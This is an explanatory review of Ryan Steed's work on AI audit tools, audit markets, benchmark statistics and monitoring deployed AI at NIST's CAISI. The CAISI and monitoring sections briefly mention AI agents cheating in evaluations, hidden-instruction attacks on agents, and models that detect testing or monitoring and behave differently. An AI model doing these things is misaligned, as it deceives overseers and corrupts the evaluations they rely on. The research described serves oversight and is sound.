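In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) surveyed tools for auditing AI. The version they posted in February 2024 covered 390 tools, and they expanded the survey to 435 for the version published in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. They defined a tool broadly, as any software, service, framework or other resource for conducting an audit, including checklists.

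They held 27 interviews with 35 people from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and campaign groups. They also sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit. These are the numbers in the first version:

| Stage | What the tools are for | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms to investigate | 45 | AI Incident Database |
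| Standards | Deciding what to expect of a system | 194 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | Controlled access to a company's models or data | 13 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence without the company | 43 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining a system's behaviour | 126 | Fairlearn |
| Audit communication | Presenting the results | 2 | Google's Facets |
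| Advocacy | Organising a response | 14 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The numbers add up to 437, presumably because some tools belong to more than one stage. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for most stages. By either set of figures, Ojewale and colleagues found about six times as many tools for evaluation (the four stages from standards to performance analysis) as for harms discovery, communication and advocacy combined. They argued that the field should put more effort into these neglected stages.

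Much of the imbalance comes from documents. The standards group includes about 75 statements of principles and 41 checklists or similar self-assessments, and only 8% of its tools contain code or data. Excluding this group lowers the ratio from 6:1 to about 3:1.

Auditors may also lack what they need even when many tools exist. Interviewees found many standards too vague and wanted help with criteria other than fairness, such as privacy. Some doubted the methods in popular software for explaining a model's decisions. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop talk based on the same research, added that evaluation tools often work in only one language and leave out the context in which people use a system.

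### Missing tools and missing access

The count alone cannot show that a lack of tools causes a lack of accountability. Ojewale and colleagues tried to find as many kinds of tool as possible rather than draw a random sample. They started with 148 tools from sources such as academic papers, news articles and government reports. They then searched Google and GitHub for more, concentrating on the stages with few examples, until they stopped finding new kinds. Concentrating on those stages should have raised their numbers, so a careless search does not explain the gap. But they searched in English and could include only publicly listed tools. Campaigners may also have useful resources that they don't call "audit tools".

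The survey is also inconsistent in what it includes. It counts general products such as Selenium, which automates a web browser, and Westlaw, a database of legal cases, but not the ordinary websites, reports and press releases that auditors use to publish their results. Auditors can explain a finding well without special software, so the figure of two communication tools is weak evidence of how well they communicate. A more convincing gap is that the team found no public registry of audit reports, where journalists and other auditors could look up earlier results.

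The interviews are better evidence of what auditors need, though they have limits too. The team began with people they knew who had done notable audits, then followed up referrals. All the interviewees were in North America or Europe, and about a quarter took part in a single group interview with government staff. The team matched people's answers to the seven stages after the interviews, rather than asking about the stages directly.

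Lack of access to data was one of the most frequent complaints. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," said an auditor from a civil society group. Another pointed out that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging heavily for the interfaces researchers used to collect posts. Companies also controlled most of the official routes to data. For-profit firms had built 75% of the transparency tools in the survey, compared with 19% of the tools for collecting data independently. Some interviewees feared that companies would show auditors only what the companies wanted them to see.

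Collecting data independently carries other risks. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its adverts with data donated by users. It implied that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required this, and dropped the claim only after the Commission called it inaccurate. Interviewees also worried that breaking a website's terms of service could lead to prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. One journalist described the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool as "insane".

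This journalist thought an exemption from the hacking law would help auditors more than the access that EU law promises to researchers. The journalist saw inside access as a possible trap because the company decides what to reveal, whereas anyone can study a system's effects from outside.

Legal and practical access seems to limit external auditors more than the number of tools does. Even if better software makes it easier for volunteers to donate data, a company can still close their accounts. When discussing advocacy, the interviewees mentioned tools less often and pointed to other obstacles, especially a lack of money. Besides new tools, Ojewale and colleagues called for long-term funding, legal reform and help with auditors' legal costs.

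The lack of tools still matters for some tasks. One government auditor said that 90% of the work was understanding tables and columns and deciding how to combine them, yet the survey found no tools designed to help auditors manage or clean data. Journalists also had to constantly repair their data-collection programs as websites changed. Shared tools with paid maintainers would save time even if the law stayed the same.

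### Standard audits and the audit market

Many investigations by journalists and campaigners begin with a suspected harm. An assurance audit is instead a routine check against fixed requirements, as in accounting. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit whose AI Governance Lab Raji advises, argues that checks against defined standards are well suited to producing specific actions (CDT, 2025). A failed check can require a company to fix a product or keep it off the market. An open-ended investigation may reveal a more serious problem but leave people disagreeing about what to do.

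The four-fifths rule, a US guideline on discrimination in hiring, is an example of such a standard. It compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. If a hiring tool accepts 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, below the threshold of 0.8, and the employer may have a problem to investigate. Two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. But the rule doesn't measure how well the tool identifies capable workers, and a tool that picks people at random would usually pass.

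Several of the people Steed and his co-authors interviewed asked for common templates and clearer guidance from regulators, though they also wanted standards that fitted particular uses. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini, in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

New laws and proposals have helped to create a fast-growing audit industry, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has observed. New York City, for example, requires a yearly audit of AI hiring tools, and consultancies including ORCAA and BABL AI help companies to comply. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to ask easy questions so that it is hired again. The company can then use a favourable report to reassure the public without changing much, a practice critics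 call "audit washing".

Companies pay for their financial audits too, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. The HireVue case suggests that the client's control over the scope is at least as serious a problem. A regulator's standard would take away some of that control. Birhane and colleagues also favoured qualifications for hired auditors, outside supervision and rules on reporting, and mentioned that a government could select and pay the auditors itself. A fixed standard covers only the harms its writers thought of, so external investigators would still have a role.

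In late 2026, outside auditing of the largest AI companies still depends mostly on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI, for example, has worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and with other outside testers. These arrangements give selected auditors better access but do little for journalists and researchers who have no agreement with the companies.

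## The Princeton fellowship and AI evaluation at NIST, 2025 to 2026

On 9 May 2025, Steed announced his dissertation defence and said he was now an AI Policy Fellow at the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence. On 15 August, he announced that he had joined the Applied Systems team at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He says on his website that the Princeton fellowship supports him while he works at NIST.

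The fellowship places technical experts in government. Princeton University's *AI Policy Fellow* advertisement, for placements starting between July and December 2025, offered a year with a federal or state agency and possible extensions. Fellows might research risk management and auditing, help evaluate AI systems, or advise an agency's leaders. The AI Lab appoints and pays them, and they give a seminar at Princeton during their term. The advertisement listed the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, as a possible host. The titles of NIST's staff pages fit this arrangement. *Ryan Steed (Assoc)* (2025) lists him as an associate, while *Stevie Bergman (Fed)* (2019) lists the head of his team as a federal employee.

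Steed's fellowship is at Princeton's AI Lab, according to his website and the notice for Princeton University's *AI Lab Policy Fellows Seminar*, where he spoke on 6 November 2025. The AI Lab is separate from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), although the two often work together. CITP co-sponsored the seminar, according to another Princeton University listing, and researchers from both signed CITP's *Comments of Researchers at Princeton University* (2025), which advised the government on its plans for AI research.

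A one-year placement that began in August 2025 would have ended in August 2026 unless Princeton extended it. Steed was probably still at NIST in March 2026, because a report from that month marks four of its eight authors as former employees, but not him. His website describes the NIST post in the present tense, but its latest news item is from December 2025, so it does not show whether he stayed beyond the first year.

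### What CAISI does

CAISI tests AI models and develops methods and voluntary guidelines for testing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research on the most capable AI models. Companies work with it voluntarily. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, including security research, national security evaluations and measurement science.

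Much of this work concerns threats and foreign competitors. CAISI assesses whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, compares American models with Chinese ones, and leads a task force of federal agencies on AI and national security. It has also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. Neil Perry, another Princeton fellow at CAISI, studies attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads.

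CAISI has some of the access that the auditors in Steed's earlier interviews lacked. Its agreements with partners, including frontier labs, give it privileged access to models before and after release, according to slides NIST (2026) presented in March. The agreements also waive the companies' terms of service so that CAISI's staff can try to break a model's safeguards. Independent auditors had told Steed and his co-authors that they feared prosecution for breaching such terms. But CAISI shares results with these partners in confidence, and companies can choose not to take part.

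### Open questions in AI measurement

Steed's work at CAISI has been about what an evaluation can prove. Evaluators score and compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In his Princeton seminar, "Does It Work?", Steed argued that standard benchmarks generally set simplistic tasks in isolated settings and may reveal little about how well AI works in a real workplace.

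The same concern runs through *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog that Steed's website dates to 2 December 2025. Keller, Steed and Bergman, writing with the rest of the Applied Systems team, listed 21 questions they considered open. More than half concern validity, or whether a test measures what its users think it measures. A company might claim that its model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark shows only that it answers certain maths problems correctly. The model may have seen those problems in training, or it may do worse when their wording changes. Keller and colleagues also asked when evaluators can trust one AI system to grade another, and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. Steed had met a version of the last problem in his doctoral research, where lowering a language model's bias score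 before fine-tuning did little to change its behaviour afterwards.

Other questions are about how to read a score. Many reports leave out error bars, and many give no human baseline. An AI diagnostic tool that is right 85% of the time could be a great help or a danger, depending on how often doctors are right about the same patients.

The last group concerns measurement in the field, including whether AI helps people do physical work such as biological laboratory research. The post has no data and does not rank its questions. It presents them as an initial selection and invites comments from readers.

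### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The team addressed one of these questions, the uncertainty of benchmark scores, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. The report distinguishes two things that people mean when they say a model is 80% accurate: benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark might have included. Steed is the third of the report's six authors, and the report came from CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

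An invented example shows why the distinction matters. An evaluator asks a model 100 questions, ten times each. The model always gets the same 50 right and the other 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and asking an eleventh time would not change that. But the model might correctly answer 44 or 57 of another 100 questions of the same kind.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For generalized accuracy, it is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions:

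0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would wrongly count ten identical answers to one question as ten pieces of evidence about other questions. The standard error would instead be 0.5 ÷ √1,000, or about 1.6 points, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 53%, when the correct one for similar questions is about 40% to 60%.

Most real models fall somewhere between perfect consistency and coin-tossing. The usual way to handle this is to split the variation in two. Let B be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. With n questions, each asked k times, the squared standard errors are:

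for benchmark accuracy: W ÷ (n × k)

for generalized accuracy: B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k)

In the example, B is 0.25 and W is zero. If the model had an even chance of answering each question correctly, B would be zero, W would be 0.25, and the figure of 1.6 points would be right for both kinds of accuracy. Repeating questions reduces only the part of the error that depends on W, so the evaluator in the example could ask each question a thousand times and learn nothing more about similar questions. Halving the error would require 400 questions.

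Evaluators often report a simple average and calculate its interval from the standard deviation divided by √n. According to NIST's *New Report* announcement, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but makes those for benchmark accuracy too wide. The choice between the two measures can affect a ranking, because some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such cases, the higher-ranked model may be better at the benchmark's questions, but there isn't good evidence that it is better at others. Steed and Caliskan's image tests raised the same doubt because they used so few pictures.

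### The statistical model and its results

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. It estimates the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple textbook version is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = c − d, where d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

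Here p is the probability of a correct answer, c is the AI model's capability and d is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, unlike p, which must be between 0 and 1. A model with a capability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 27% chance on a harder one (d = 2).

Difficulty is a "random effect" in this formula: the statistician treats the questions as a sample from a larger population and estimates σ², the variance of difficulty in that population. Capability is a fixed quantity, and including both kinds of effect makes the statistical model "mixed". To get generalized accuracy, the statistician averages p over the whole range of difficulty. If difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 were equally common, the AI model above would score about 65% overall, not the 73% it would score on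 a question of average difficulty.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier language models. They used the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They compared the GLMM with the simple average and with a "regression-free" method, which also averages the scores but accounts for repeated answers.

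On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of each model's accuracy and differed mainly in their uncertainty. For generalized accuracy, the simple average had the widest confidence intervals and the GLMM the narrowest. An evaluator could therefore get a more precise estimate from the same test if the GLMM's extra assumptions hold.

The GLMM also provided details about the benchmarks that an overall score does not. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI. Either different questions are hard for people and for AI models, or the labels are unreliable even for people.

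Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show how separating B from W can be useful. One has word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. A set of the models averaged about 83% on both. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when asked the same question again, but their success varied more from one question to another. On the logic problems it was the other way round, so someone using a model for logic would have more reason to ask each question twice.

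The approach depends on assumptions that a benchmark may not meet. Generalized accuracy makes sense only if the questions resemble a fair sample of some wider set, yet people who write benchmarks rarely draw their questions at random from a defined population. The simple formula above also assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, and that difficulties follow a bell curve. The invented example doesn't fit a bell curve because its questions fall into two extreme groups with nothing in between. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs need more assumptions than the regression-free method and work as described when they are "well specified", but an evaluator can check some of these assumptions against the data.

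Formulas of this kind cannot measure whether a benchmark's questions matter. A narrow interval around a score of 90% would still be misleading if the model had memorised the answers, or if the buyer wanted the model for work that is little like an exam. The report helps evaluators report the uncertainty in a benchmark score more honestly, but it does not resolve most of the December list.

### Monitoring AI systems after release

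In March 2026 NIST published a second report co-written by Steed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system and the components it directly works with once the system is at least partly in use. The definition excludes wider measures, such as how many businesses use AI. Tests before release cannot cover every way people will use a system, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests.

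Steed is the fourth of eight authors. CAISI held the workshops behind the report in April and May 2025, and the cutoff for the literature was June, two months before he arrived. He presumably contributed to the later analysis and writing.

Three online workshops included 33 people from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Those figures add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of more than 250. CAISI did not record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are only nearly word for word. Staff also collected 87 papers by starting with a few that CAISI's experts suggested and following their references.

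To sort this material, the team first drafted a set of categories from 23 of the papers. They asked three language models to propose categories from the same abstracts, combined the results and revised them after hearing from the workshops. Two reviewers then assigned the workshop statements to the final six categories:

| Type of monitoring | Main question | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
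| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to check it against are often late, costly or unavailable |
| Operational | Is the service reliable? | Records are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Operators know little about who uses it and why |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
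| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Rules vary between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm may be spread thinly over thousands of people |

Many problems affected all six. Participants wanted trusted standards and better ways to share information about incidents. Existing incident databases use different criteria, and some participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Organisations have little reason to publicise their own failures. Monitoring costs money, needs scarce experts and can threaten users' privacy, since even anonymous activity logs may contain enough detail to identify someone.

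Addressing some of these difficulties can make others worse. Detailed logs help investigators reconstruct what went wrong but increase the risk to privacy. Human reviewers can catch mistakes that an automated monitor misses, but may not keep up when a company suddenly adds many users. Models with openly published weights are especially hard to track because anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

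Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. That is plausible, but the comparison is rough because their chart counts individual comments from the workshops but counts papers with at least one relevant passage from the literature. The results also depend on whom CAISI invited and which papers it began with. More than half the people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, though they could choose several roles.

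The report is more reliable as a list of problems than as a measure of how common or serious they are. It does not test any monitoring method or estimate what good monitoring would cost. It also does not settle who should monitor a system, how often, or who has to fix the problems. Participants disagreed or were unsure about whether the amount of monitoring should depend on the risk or on the particular use.

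One participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" The report lists this as an open question, but Steed's earlier work with Birhane and Raji partly answers it. They define an audit as requiring a stated expectation and separate auditors. Monitoring, as Rao and colleagues define it, requires neither, so a company can do it alone. Monitoring records could still give an outside auditor better evidence than a single test, if the company agreed to share them. Another participant asked how anyone could trust a company's internal checks on its own compliance, which raises the same conflict of interest that Steed and his co-authors had found in audits.
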